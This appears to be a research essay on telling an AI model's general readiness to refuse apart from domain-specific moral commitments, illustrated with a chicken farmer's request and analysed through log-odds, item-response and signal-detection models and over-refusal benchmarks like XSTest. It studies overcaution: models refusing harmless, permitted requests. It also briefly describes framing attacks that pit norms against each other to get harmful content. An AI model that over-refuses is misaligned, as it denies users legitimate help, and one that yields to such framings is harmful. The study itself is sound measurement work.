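# Separating general refusal propensity from domain-specific moral commitments in language models

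## What a refusal is and why it is ambiguous evidence of a value

A refusal is a response that declines all of a request or its core. Companies train large language models to refuse some requests, and researchers who study the models' ethical dispositions often treat refusals as evidence. If a model won't help someone torment a dog, for example, it may hold some value concerning animals. But if the model also refuses many other kinds of requests, this refusal is little evidence of a value specific to animals. Researchers can measure the difference between these cases without deciding which requests a model ought to refuse.

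The usual definitions of refusal leave out motive. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) formally defines refusal with a function r(S, I, O), where S is the developer's standing instructions, I is the user's messages, and O is the model's output. The function equals 1 if the output partly or completely declines the instruction, and 0 otherwise. In practice, human annotators determine the value, and an output counts as a refusal if the share of annotators who call it one reaches a chosen threshold. With four annotators and a threshold of 0.75, three votes are enough. A refusal in this sense is a property of a text, and several quite different processes can produce the same text.

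### One request, several explanations

Suppose a farmer who raises chickens for meat asks a chatbot for a plan to increase stocking density from 15 to 20 birds per square metre, and the model replies that it can't help. The model may have refused because it gives weight to the chickens' welfare, since tighter stocking leaves each bird less room, but other explanations fit the reply just as well.

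The model may readily refuse any request that looks as if it could hurt someone, whatever the subject. Such a model would probably also refuse questions about lock-picking or tax loopholes. This tendency, called general refusal propensity, is the main alternative to the animal-welfare explanation.

The wording of the request may also have caused the refusal. The farmer's message might mention slaughter, and Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, found that adding one unrelated harm-related word to a request raised refusals by 10 to 49 percentage points across eight models. Phrasing matters even when no single word stands out. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, gives an example in which the model o3 answered a terse technical question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge but flatly refused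 a reworded version that asked for the same information.

The model could also be following a rule about law or company policy. Some jurisdictions cap stocking density, and the model may refuse because it suspects that the farmer wants to exceed the cap, without any concern for the birds. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd, illegitimately imposed or open to a justified exception, and the models refused 75.4% of the requests. Such a model might refuse to help a farmer exceed a stocking limit even if the limit protected neither birds nor people.

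Developers' documents give some idea of which rules might lead a model to refuse. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The rules in it that no user can override mostly bar conduct that could contribute to catastrophic risks, physically harm people, break laws or undermine the ranking of instructions. That summary doesn't mention animals, so a model that follows it seems more likely to refuse the farmer because of the law than because of the chickens. If the plan is lawful, OpenAI would apparently want the model to write it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), also from OpenAI, discusses a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer supplies the plan, while the example of a violation opens with ethical questions instead. An OpenAI model that refused the farmer would probably be doing something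 the company had not set out to teach.

What looks like a refusal may also come from a separate filter rather than the model. Commercial chatbots often use such filters to block requests or replies. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, and in 2% of cases an error message showed that a filter had been triggered. They sensibly excluded those cases from their analysis of refusals, because a block by a filter is not evidence about the model's dispositions.

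Finally, the model may be unable to do the job. It has no information about the size of the barn or the capacity of the fans, so a plan would be guesswork.

Several of these causes can operate at once. A model that refused might give some weight to the birds and be overcautious in general, yet it might have complied if the message had not contained the word "slaughter".

### "Cannot" and "should not"

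Inability differs in kind from the other explanations for a refusal. Von Recum and colleagues mark the difference by sorting refusals into 16 categories under two headings, "cannot" and "should not". "Cannot" refusals cover missing skills, missing information, false premises and formats the model doesn't handle, such as images. "Should not" refusals cover illegality, privacy, dangerous information, sexual or offensive content, and developer instructions that forbid the task. Only "should not" refusals could express a moral value, and many of them don't, such as those that follow a developer's ban on discussing competitors.

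Refusals based on missing knowledge and refusals based on safety sound alike. English speakers say "I can't help with that" for both, and models have learned to do the same. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built matched prompts to separate the two. One template asks how to find a certain person's phone number. The model has nothing to find if the person is fictional, and should not look if the person is real and private. Each of these two prompts is paired with a near-copy that the model should answer, which gives sets of four. A farming version could ask what stocking density an invented farm used in 1987 in one prompt, and how to hide overcrowding from an inspector in the other.

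Some requests belong under both headings, such as a request to a text-only model for a gory picture. Many refusals give no reason, so the annotator has to guess it from the request. When four annotators independently labelled 501 refusals for von Recum and colleagues, all four chose the same category in just 27% of cases, and in about a tenth of cases they chose four or more different categories between them. The sample deliberately favoured unusual refusals, so everyday ones are probably easier to label. In a decision that bears directly on the chicken farm, the researchers decided against a category for refusals that appeal to ethics, because ethical language appeared mostly alongside the other categories.

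### How developers train refusals

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. It learns to refuse mostly during a later stage, post-training, in which developers shape how it answers requests.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, or training by imitation. Developers pair ordinary requests with good answers and harmful requests with polite refusals, then adjust the model to make those replies more probable. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* with 20,000 ordinary pairs and 1,000 refusals. Two of their three models then rejected over 90% of harmful prompts, but also more than 20% of prompts that merely looked harmful, such as a manager asking how to "eliminate jobs".

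Lu and colleagues explain the spillover with a relation that holds approximately for small training steps:

ΔP(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

Here x is a prompt in the training data, y is the reply paired with it, and x′ is some other prompt. Training on x also changes the probability that the model gives reply y to x′, roughly in proportion to K, which measures how similarly the two prompts act on the model's parameters. The farmer can therefore get a refusal even if the training data contains no farming prompts, as long as the request about crowding chickens resembles, inside the network, prompts that were refused in the data. The equation doesn't determine which prompts those are. If they are requests about cruelty to animals, the refusal has at least something to do with animals, but if they are harmful requests of every sort, it reflects a general readiness to refuse.

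Developers also train chatbots on feedback. People compare pairs of replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot towards replies that score well. Von Recum and colleagues point out that in early work of this kind, annotators chose the less harmful reply without a written definition of harm, which left their reasons unrecorded. In a later variant, an AI system judges the replies using a written list of principles. Its instructions used words like "toxic" and "dangerous", and the system had to work out what they covered.

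Written specifications can be a good deal more detailed. In the OpenAI method that Yuan and colleagues describe, every safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and every category has a text that sets out which outputs are unsafe. A model first writes example answers with that text in view, reasoning about it as it goes. Developers train on the reasoning and the answers but remove the text from the prompt, so that the model learns to recall it. Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

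r = h · s

where h is the helpfulness of the reply and s its compliance with the specification, each between 0 and 1. Some invented numbers for the farmer show how this works. If the specification allows the plan, a complete plan might earn 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and a refusal that suggests better ventilation instead 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If the specification forbids the plan, the complete version earns 0.9 × 0 = 0 and the refusal wins with the same 0.4. The birds enter the sum only through what the specification says about them. The reward also depends on the prompt and the final reply alone, so two models that refuse in the same words on different grounds earn the same score.

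This method also makes refusals harder to count. It replaces the older choice between complying and refusing with three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that stays general and leaves out the risky detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Evaluators may differ on whether a safe-completion counts as a refusal.

### How benchmarks sort requests

Researchers measure refusals with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts, usually sorted into harm categories. These categories vary widely. According to the survey by von Recum and colleagues, BeaverTails has 14 categories, including "Animal Abuse"; HarmBench has seven, none named for animals; and SORRY-Bench has 45, with ten prompts in each. With ten prompts, one changed answer moves a category's refusal rate by ten percentage points.

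The farmer's request does not clearly fit any category in such a scheme. Most people would not call raising density within the law "Animal Abuse". It might go under BeaverTails' "Non-Violent Unethical Behavior", or a benchmark designer could class it as harmless and count the refusal as an error. Either way, the category describes the request. An 80% refusal rate under "Animal Abuse" means that the model declined eight in ten prompts about abusing animals. A model that declined eight in ten prompts on every subject would have the same rate.

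### How researchers score a reply

Researchers also have to decide which of thousands of replies are refusals. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists the three common methods: searching for telltale phrases, running a classifier trained to spot refusals, and asking a general-purpose language model to judge.

String matching, which searches replies for set phrases, takes little compute, but it can count helpful replies as refusals and miss real ones. The list in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) has 22 entries, including "illegal" and "harmful", and a reply that contains any of them anywhere is flagged. A complete stocking plan that warns the farmer about illegal densities would count as a refusal. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), two people labelled 200 replies and found 94 refusals, of which a list of 31 phrases missed 41. The list also produced a few false alarms,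 so the refusal rate was 28.5% by string matching and 47% by human judgement. A trained classifier agreed with the human labels on 90% of the same replies and would have given a rate of 50%. String matching can do better where models refuse in stock phrases. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), it matched human labels on 90.0% of replies, compared with 96.3% for a classifier.

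A model judge can follow a more elaborate rulebook, but then the result depends on the rulebook. Zhang and colleagues count only replies that contain an explicit statement of refusal. The judge in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) also counts evasive remarks and answers stripped of usable detail, and marks requests for clarification as ambiguous. Li and colleagues ignore what the reply announces and ask whether it delivers the task fully, partly or not at all, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then comply, or the reverse. Four possible replies to the farmer come out like this, on a literal reading of each rule:

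| Reply to the farmer | 22-phrase list | Zhang and colleagues | *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | refusal | refusal | refusal | non-compliance |
| General remarks on crowding, no plan, no word of refusal | no refusal | no refusal | refusal | non-compliance |
| Full plan with a warning about illegal densities | refusal | no refusal | no refusal | full compliance |
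| A question about the size of the barn | no refusal | no refusal | ambiguous | non-compliance |

People also find partial refusals hard to classify. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators agreed on 97% of refusals but only 49% of partial refusals. A refusal rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what was counted as a refusal.

None of these counts separates refusals by reason. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) names five grounds for refusal found in its data, including lack of context, inability to play an assigned persona and objection to the content, but its string match scores all five alike. Li and colleagues do code the reason given in each reply, as none, incapacity, policy or ethics. About 70% of the refusals they collected gave ethical reasons and 23% gave none. But the stated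 reason is a product of the same training as the refusal. Yuan and colleagues, for example, train for refusals that are meant to include a brief rationale, so a model may mention the suffering of hens because it has learned to include a rationale when it refuses. A stated ethical reason is therefore some evidence of a value, but weaker evidence than it appears to be.

### Why the reason matters

How a model responds to other requests depends on why it refused the first one. If it gives weight to animal welfare, that concern should also show in its answer to a fish farmer who asks about crowding in tanks, even if the question is bland, technical and raises no legal issue. If the word "slaughter" triggered the refusal, the model should comply when the request uses a synonym. A model that is overcautious in general may refuse the fish farmer too, but it will also refuse people whose questions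 have nothing to do with animals. OpenAI acknowledges in its account of its own training that a model can produce the "right" outputs for unintended reasons and then behave differently in situations that training didn't cover.

The farmer can't tell from one reply which of these models wrote it, but patterns across many prompts might show this. Researchers look for such patterns with over-refusal benchmarks, which are sets of acceptable requests that look harmful, and with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding common traits behind many test scores.

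The reason for a refusal also affects what remains after a developer makes the model less prone to refuse. Developers have a commercial reason to do this because customers dislike pointless refusals, but according to Lu and colleagues, earlier remedies often also weakened the refusal of truly harmful requests. If the model refused the farmer's request out of a general readiness to refuse, such a remedy would remove the refusal, and anyone who had taken it for concern about chickens would wrongly conclude that the model had lost a value. If the model does give weight to the birds, it might still stop refusing, but the concern should appear in some other form, such as a plan that explains what 20 birds per square metre does to their legs and lungs, and a count of refusals would miss that difference.

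## Defining general refusal propensity and a domain-specific moral commitment

To distinguish a model's concern for chickens from a general readiness to refuse, researchers need definitions that predict how the model will answer untested prompts.

General refusal propensity and moral commitment are both dispositions, which means that they consist in what a system would do under given conditions. The usual example is fragility: a glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if someone struck it. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, treat the tendencies of AI systems in the same way and write them as

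p(v | π, θ)

A disposition is the probability of a behaviour v, given the features π of the situation and the properties θ of the system. A researcher measures it by holding θ fixed, varying π and recording how the probability of v changes.

General refusal propensity is a model's readiness to refuse across unrelated domains, whatever the moral content of the request. A domain-specific moral commitment is a stable disposition to weigh the considerations of one moral domain, beyond what general refusal propensity predicts. A model weighs a consideration if the consideration changes what it does, whether or not the model has feelings or beliefs about it.

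The researcher also has to decide whether to measure the trained model alone or the model together with the developer's instructions and filters. Voudouris and colleagues compare a filtered model to a fragile glass in a protective box. The glass is as fragile as before, but the glass and box together are a different object with different dispositions. Either is reasonable to measure, as long as the researcher states which one was measured.

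### A model in log-odds

The simplest way to relate the two quantities is to add up the influences on a refusal. Percentages don't add well, since nothing can raise a refusal rate of 80% by 30 points, so statisticians use log-odds instead. If p is the probability of a refusal, the odds are p / (1 − p), and their natural logarithm is 0 at 50%, about 1.39 at 80% and −1.39 at 20%. For a model m and a test prompt i from domain d,

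log[p / (1 − p)] = α(m) + β(m, d) + s(i) + x(i)

Here α(m) is the general refusal propensity of model m, and β(m, d) is its additional tendency to refuse in domain d. The severity of the harm in request i is s(i), and x(i) represents surface features such as the word "slaughter". Without β and x, this is the Rasch model with a refusal counted as a "success". The Rasch model is the simplest model in item response theory, a family of methods that estimate the traits of test-takers together with the properties of test items.

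Suppose models A and B each refuse 80% of animal prompts. A also refuses 80% of privacy and tax prompts, while B refuses 20% of each. All the prompts are equally severe and neutrally worded, so s and x are zero. If each model's domain terms average zero, A has an α of 1.39 and a β of zero in every domain. B has an α of −0.46, with a β of 1.85 for animals and −0.92 for both privacy and tax.

### Why the domain term is relative

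The rule that domain terms average zero is a convention. Adding 1 to model B's α and subtracting 1 from each of its βs leaves every predicted refusal rate unchanged, so refusal data can't distinguish the two sets of numbers. The data determine only the differences between domain terms, and the difference between animals and privacy in model B is 2.77 under any convention.

A model's animal term also depends on which other domains are in the comparison. If the researchers had compared animal requests with two kinds of weapons request, and B had refused 95% of both, B's animal term would be −1.04 instead of 1.85, even with the same replies about animals.

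Severity is supposed to account for this difference, because weapons requests are worse. But that requires a common scale for requests about crowded barns and requests about home-made bombs, and inferring the scale from how often models refuse would be circular. Voudouris and colleagues criticize much of the item response theory in AI evaluation for this circularity. In those studies, a "difficult" item is just one that many systems failed, and the estimates shift when researchers add or drop systems. Voudouris and colleagues want researchers to score the relevant features of each item in advance, without looking at how systems perform. People could rate severity this way, though they might well disagree about how much a hen's discomfort counts.

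Comparing models avoids part of the problem. If the researchers have misjudged the severity of all animal prompts by the same amount, the error shifts A and B equally. The distance between animals and privacy is 2.77 in B and zero in A, and the difference between those distances doesn't depend on the error. It shows that B treats animals more distinctively than A does. The comparison would not detect a commitment that every model shared to the same degree.

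Matched control prompts allow a comparison within one model. A matched control matches another prompt in topic, wording and form but lacks the morally relevant feature. Here the farmer might ask for a plan to reduce stocking density from 20 birds per square metre to 15. The terms α, β and x are about the same for both prompts, so they cancel when we subtract one log-odds from the other. If B refuses the original 80% of the time and the control 5% of the time, the difference in log-odds is 4.33. A third model, C, might refuse the original 80% of the time and the control 75% of the time, a difference of 0.29. C could have a large domain term, but the term would mostly reflect reluctance to discuss chickens.

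So a large β isn't yet a commitment. The equation needs one more quantity, which lets severity count for more in some models and domains than in others:

log[p / (1 − p)] = α(m) + β(m, d) + w(m, d) · s(i) + x(i)

The weight w is the better candidate for a moral commitment, while β now covers reluctance about the topic. A model with a high w in every domain responds to harm in general, including harm to animals. To show that it gives *special* weight to animals, researchers would have to compare w across domains, which again raises the problem of a common scale.

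### What a commitment predicts

Even a well-estimated w comes from refusals alone, and a commitment should have other consequences.

Most directly, the model's behaviour should follow the features that matter morally. Its resistance should grow as the farmer proposes 20 birds per square metre, then 25, then 30, and should ease if the plan includes changes that actually protect the birds. Graded tests of concern for AI welfare raise the stakes in similar steps.

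Morally irrelevant features should not change a model's answers, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgements. They concluded that earlier findings about those judgements did not hold up. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They gave eight models 1,000 short moral cases and asked for the morally relevant features of each. They then added an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an old chat history as noise. The number of features the models listed often changed, but the similarity in meaning stayed above a preset threshold.

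These results don't necessarily conflict, because a model could list the same considerations each time and still choose differently. Indifference to labels and chat histories is also weak evidence by itself, because a model that refuses everything would show it too. A test of indifference therefore has to come with a test of response. Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, in *Nature*, similarly call for both adversarial and confirmatory tests before crediting a language model with moral competence.

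A commitment should also affect behavior other than refusals. Philosophers call a disposition "multi-track" if it has several pairs of trigger and outcome, and *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (2024) applies this notion to human ethical preferences. Concern for chickens would be multi-track. It would lead a model to refuse to help someone torment a bird and to mention leg problems when a farmer asks for general advice. It would also affect the settings the model chose if it were running the barn's ventilation.

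A model's self-reports are a poor substitute for these observations. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of 2,500 replies to behavioural prompts and found that the two differed.

Finally, the pattern should hold across paraphrases, languages, long conversations and different developer instructions. No model will be perfectly stable, so a researcher should report the settings in which the weight stayed consistent.

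### Three hard cases

A model may be strict everywhere and still give extra weight to one domain. Suppose it refuses 95 of 100 privacy prompts and 99 of 100 animal prompts. The gap is only four percentage points, but it is 1.65 in log-odds, and the same shift would raise a more lenient model's refusal rate from 20% to 57%. But the estimate depends on a few replies. If the model had complied with two animal prompts instead of one, the log-odds gap would fall to 0.95. Milder prompts would help because they lower the refusal rates from near 100%, and so would tasks in which refusing isn't an option.

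In other cases the commitment calls for helping. A farm worker might ask for help filming illegal cruelty for an inspector, despite the employer's ban on cameras. A model that gives weight to animals should refuse this request *less* often than its general propensity predicts, just as a concern for fairness would favour helping people evade some of the unjust rules in Pattison and colleagues' prompts. The severity term therefore needs a sign, positive where complying would hurt the animals and negative where refusing would. With a weight of 2 and equal numbers of prompts at +1 and −1, the two effects cancel in the average log-odds. The domain's overall refusal rate could then look ordinary even though the model responds strongly to what happens to the animals.

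The third case is a narrow trained rule. A developer might train a model to refuse requests about cockfighting but give it no other training about animals. The model might then refuse reworded requests and comply with a matched control about a film that uses puppet birds. It would have a large w on a benchmark with mostly cockfighting prompts. But it would still give the plan to the chicken farmer and to the fish farmer who wants to crowd a tank. A commitment to animal welfare should apply to cases that share little with the training data except the reason for concern.

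Breadth comes in degrees, and I don't think there is a sharp line between a rule and a commitment.

A rule against hurting any animal in any way, with an exception for vets who must cause pain to treat an animal, would predict the same behaviour as a moral commitment, so it would count as one for the purposes of measurement.

### Too little and too much

The farm worker's request shows why a high propensity score, unlike a high capability score, is not always good. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Voudouris and colleagues define capabilities as varying with the demands of a task, such as the number of digits in a sum, and propensities as varying with incentives, such as how well the user justifies the request or whether anyone seems to be watching.

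More capability normally means more success. The standard formula is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the item, a the item's discrimination (how sharply success rises around b), and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, replace this with a two-sided, or bilogistic, model for propensities. Each item has a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, and success is likely only between them:

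P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

The constant A makes the curve peak at 1. The researchers also steepen the slope for narrow bands, so that the chance of success at either limit stays near 50%. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the last factor becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the one for capabilities.

Their example concerns risk aversion. A model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest average value, $15. On the risk-aversion scale, the band runs from −3 to 1. With a starting slope of 1, a model at −1 succeeds every time, and one at the upper limit of 1 succeeds about 54% of the time. An overcautious model at 3 and a reckless one at −5 each succeed about 4% of the time.

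Concern for animals could work similarly in a task where the model advises the farmer. A model with too little concern would leave out the damage to the birds' legs, and one with too much would raise so many objections that the plan would be hard to find. But someone has to decide where the band lies, which is a judgement about how the model ought to behave. The log-odds model doesn't require this judgement, because it describes how readily a model refuses without classing any refusal as a success.

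Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also distinguish a "neutral demand" from no demand. Adding up a feed bill makes no demand on concern for animals, because a model can do it whatever its level of concern. Writing an even-handed summary of the debate over cages makes a neutral demand, because a strong leaning either way would bias the summary.

To test the approach, the researchers used system prompts to elicit seven levels of each of four propensities in 12 models: preferring red to blue, risk aversion, introversion and answering beyond one's knowledge. For most combinations, the estimated propensity closely matched the prompted level, with correlations of 0.9 or more. They then predicted which questions models would answer correctly on benchmarks that weren't used to train the predictor. Adding propensities to capabilities improved the predictions by 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and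 1 is perfect, a small but statistically significant gain.

None of the four propensities is moral. The later battery by Romero and colleagues covers 28 propensities, including benevolence and universalism, but so far they have checked only the test items. An AI annotator recovered the intended band exactly for 30.5% of items and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. System prompts also shifted the models easily, which is a problem for anyone looking for stable commitments. If moral propensities shift as easily, a measurement will describe a model together with its instructions.

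### Checking a measure against other measures

A researcher who has scored many models for concern about animals still needs to know whether the score measures that concern, which is a question of construct validity. A standard approach in psychology comes from Campbell and Fiske (1959), who require two kinds of evidence in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Different methods of measuring one trait should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should agree less (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies both criteria to collections of AI benchmarks.

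On their account, every test combines a trait with a method, and both affect the score. Separating their effects requires at least two traits and two methods. Suppose researchers score many models on concern for animals and concern for privacy, first by refusal rates and then by how much weight the models give each concern in ordinary advice. The correlations below are invented and calculated across models, and the figures in brackets show how well each measure agrees with a repeat of itself.

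| | Refusal: animals | Refusal: privacy | Advice: animals | Advice: privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal: animals | (0.90) | | | |
| Refusal: privacy | 0.75 | (0.90) | | |
| Advice: animals | 0.50 | 0.20 | (0.85) | |
| Advice: privacy | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 | (0.85) |

Scores from the two methods correlate moderately for animals (0.50) and for privacy (0.45), which is convergent evidence. These correlations exceed those between measures that share neither domain nor method (0.20 and 0.15), so the refusal scores contain something specific to each domain. But refusals about animals correlate even more strongly with refusals about privacy (0.75), so much of what the refusal scores measure is a general tendency to refuse. If the 0.50 were 0.20, the matrix would contain no evidence of a commitment to animals, however often the models refused to hurt them.

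Campbell and Fiske found that method dominated in this way in much of the psychology of their time. In one study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while their ratings of courtesy and a word-association test of courtesy correlated at 0.13. Campbell and Fiske also observed that one tester may want to measure a trait that another considers a nuisance. For example, a habit of agreeing with every statement distorts an opinion survey, but a psychologist may want to study the habit itself. Similarly, general refusal propensity contaminates a test of moral commitments but is also worth measuring in its own right.

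Existing AI benchmarks often do poorly by these criteria. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* and compared the resulting rankings. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed only weakly. Sometimes benchmarks with a common design, such as the same scoring format, agreed more than benchmarks for the same concept. One measure of social bias ranked models more like tests of reasoning than like other tests of bias. Weak agreement makes a single score hard to interpret, but it doesn't prove that a benchmark is invalid, since two designers may mean different things by "refusal".

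### The objection that models have only shallow dispositions

Some philosophers doubt that language models have moral commitments at all. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, argues that training on human preferences only reinforces shallow dispositions to respond to certain prompts in certain ways. A model that has learned to refuse to give instructions for building a bomb will usually refuse for a missile as well, but its refusals don't extend to cleverly framed requests. Many successful attacks set two norms against each other, for instance by asking for hateful arguments so that a student can prepare for a debate. People can reason about which norm matters more, but according to Millière, the wording of the prompt determines which learned disposition a model follows.

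To really deliberate, a model would have to notice a conflict between norms, resolve it by weighing how much each norm matters in context, and act on the result. Millière used DeepSeek R1, a 2025 model, to test whether models that write out their reasoning meet this standard. In some cases, R1 mentioned a safety concern in its reasoning but still supplied the harmful content in its answer. On this view, a model's apparent concern for chickens might be a loose collection of responses that would disappear under the right framing.

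A researcher can accept much of this and still measure the disposition. Voudouris and colleagues point out that an engineer can find the force that breaks a glass without explaining why glass is brittle. The engineer does need evidence that force causes the breaking. Likewise, a researcher needs evidence that the birds' welfare changes the model's replies, but doesn't need to identify the mechanism. Millière also defines alignment by behaviour, to avoid taking a position on what it would mean for an AI system to have moral values. The definition of a commitment used here is also behavioural.

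If the disposition is shallow, however, as the objection holds, then w, the weight on animal welfare, should drop sharply when the farmer's request is framed as a debate exercise or a professor's thought experiment. Researchers can test this by using the same stocking densities in those framings. If w collapses, the model has at most a commitment confined to ordinary requests. If w holds steady, the case for shallowness in that domain weakens but doesn't disappear, because Millière expects failures on prompts that nobody anticipated. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that no mature theory yet identifies which features of a situation matter to AI systems. A researcher who has tried 50 framings therefore has little basis for predicting what the model will do in one that differs from all of them.

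## Over-refusal benchmarks: separating the refusal threshold from sensitivity to harm

A model that refuses nearly all harmful requests may simply refuse nearly all requests. *Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) presents an extreme example, a small model with an internal switch that controls whether it refuses. With the switch set to refuse, the model declined all 200 harmful prompts in a common benchmark, a perfect safety score, but it also declined all 250 harmless ones.

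Researchers test models on harmful prompts as well as the harmless ones in an over-refusal benchmark. This lets them estimate separately how readily a model refuses and how well its refusals distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Sensitivity and threshold

The method comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes the theory's basic model as an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Here the signal is harm and the report is a refusal.

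Suppose that every prompt produces some amount of evidence of harm, x, inside the model. The amount varies from prompt to prompt, but harmful prompts produce more on average. Suppose also that x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for each kind of prompt, and put zero halfway between the two means. The distance between the means is the sensitivity, d′, so the harmless curve is centred on −d′/2 and the harmful one on d′/2. The model refuses whenever x is above its threshold, c. Its refusal rates on harmful prompts (H) and harmless prompts (F) are then

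H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Applying the inverse of Φ, written z, to both sides gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting one from the other leaves d′, and adding them leaves −2c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A d′ of zero means the model refuses harmful and harmless prompts equally often. A negative c means the model tends to refuse, and a positive c means it tends not to.

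Take two invented models, P and Q:

| Model | Harmful refused (H) | Harmless refused (F) | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 40% | 1.64 | −0.25 | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| Q | 80% | 5% | 0.84 | −1.64 | 2.49 | 0.40 |

P refuses more harmful and more harmless prompts than Q, and it is worse at telling the two apart. Counting only refusals of harmful prompts makes P look safer. If a developer lowered Q's refusal threshold until Q also refused 95% of harmful prompts, and its sensitivity stayed the same, Q would refuse 20% of harmless prompts, half as many as P.

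In the log-odds model, a low threshold corresponds roughly to a high α or β, the language model's readiness to refuse in general or in one domain. Sensitivity corresponds roughly to w, the weight on severity, multiplied by the gap in severity between the harmful and harmless prompts. Both estimates therefore depend on the severity of the prompts. For example, replacing the harmless prompts with blander ones raises d′ even though the language model hasn't changed.

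The formulas also break down at refusal rates of 0% and 100%, where z is infinite. The usual correction adds half a refusal to the count and one prompt to the total, so 200 refusals out of 200 become 200.5 out of 201. With this correction, the model with the switch set to refuse has a d′ of about zero.

A more serious problem is the assumption that both curves have the same spread. Suppose the means are 2 apart, and the standard deviation of the evidence is 1 for harmless prompts and 1.5 for harmful ones. Moving the threshold from the harmless mean to the harmful mean would then raise the calculated d′ from 1.33 to 2, even though the evidence hasn't changed. A single pair of refusal rates isn't enough to test whether the spreads are equal, so when two models have very different thresholds, a small difference in d′ is weak evidence that they differ in sensitivity.

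### XSTest

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is one of the first test suites for over-refusal, and its prompts were written by hand. It has 250 safe prompts, 25 for each of ten reasons why a harmless question might look harmful. Some use words with two meanings, as in a question about buying a can of coke. Others mention violence in a video game or ask for the private details of a fictional character. The suite also has 200 unsafe prompts, which are small edits of the safe ones. For example, a question about killing a Python process (a running program) becomes one about killing a person.

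The researchers tested three models, two of them with and without a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. They labelled every reply by hand as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. Their counts of full refusals, with the correction, give these values:

| Model | Harmless refused | Harmful refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
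| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 99.5% | 2.74 | −1.06 |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 97.5% | 2.99 | −0.42 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 23.5% | 1.61 | 1.52 |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% | 2.44 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% | 3.43 | −0.21 |

Removing Llama 2's system prompt mostly moved its refusal threshold. The safety prompt for Mistral 7B greatly lowered the threshold but also seems to have improved the model's sensitivity to harm. Röttger and colleagues blame over-refusal on "lexical overfitting", an excessive response to particular words, because models refused questions whose innocent meaning was obvious. Llama 2 with its original prompt fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that placed violent words in a safe context.

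These values depend on how the researchers treat partial refusals and on who classifies the replies. Llama 2 with its original prompt partly refused another 21.6% of the harmless prompts, often by objecting to the literal meaning of a phrase and then answering the real question. Counting those replies as refusals lowers its threshold from −1.06 to −1.53. When people classified the replies for Röttger and colleagues, they found that GPT-4 refused 97.5% of the harmful prompts, but when GPT-4 classified them, the figure was 88%. This lowers GPT-4's d′ from 3.43 to 2.67 and raises its c from −0.21 to 0.17, so it appears to lean slightly towards answering instead of refusing.

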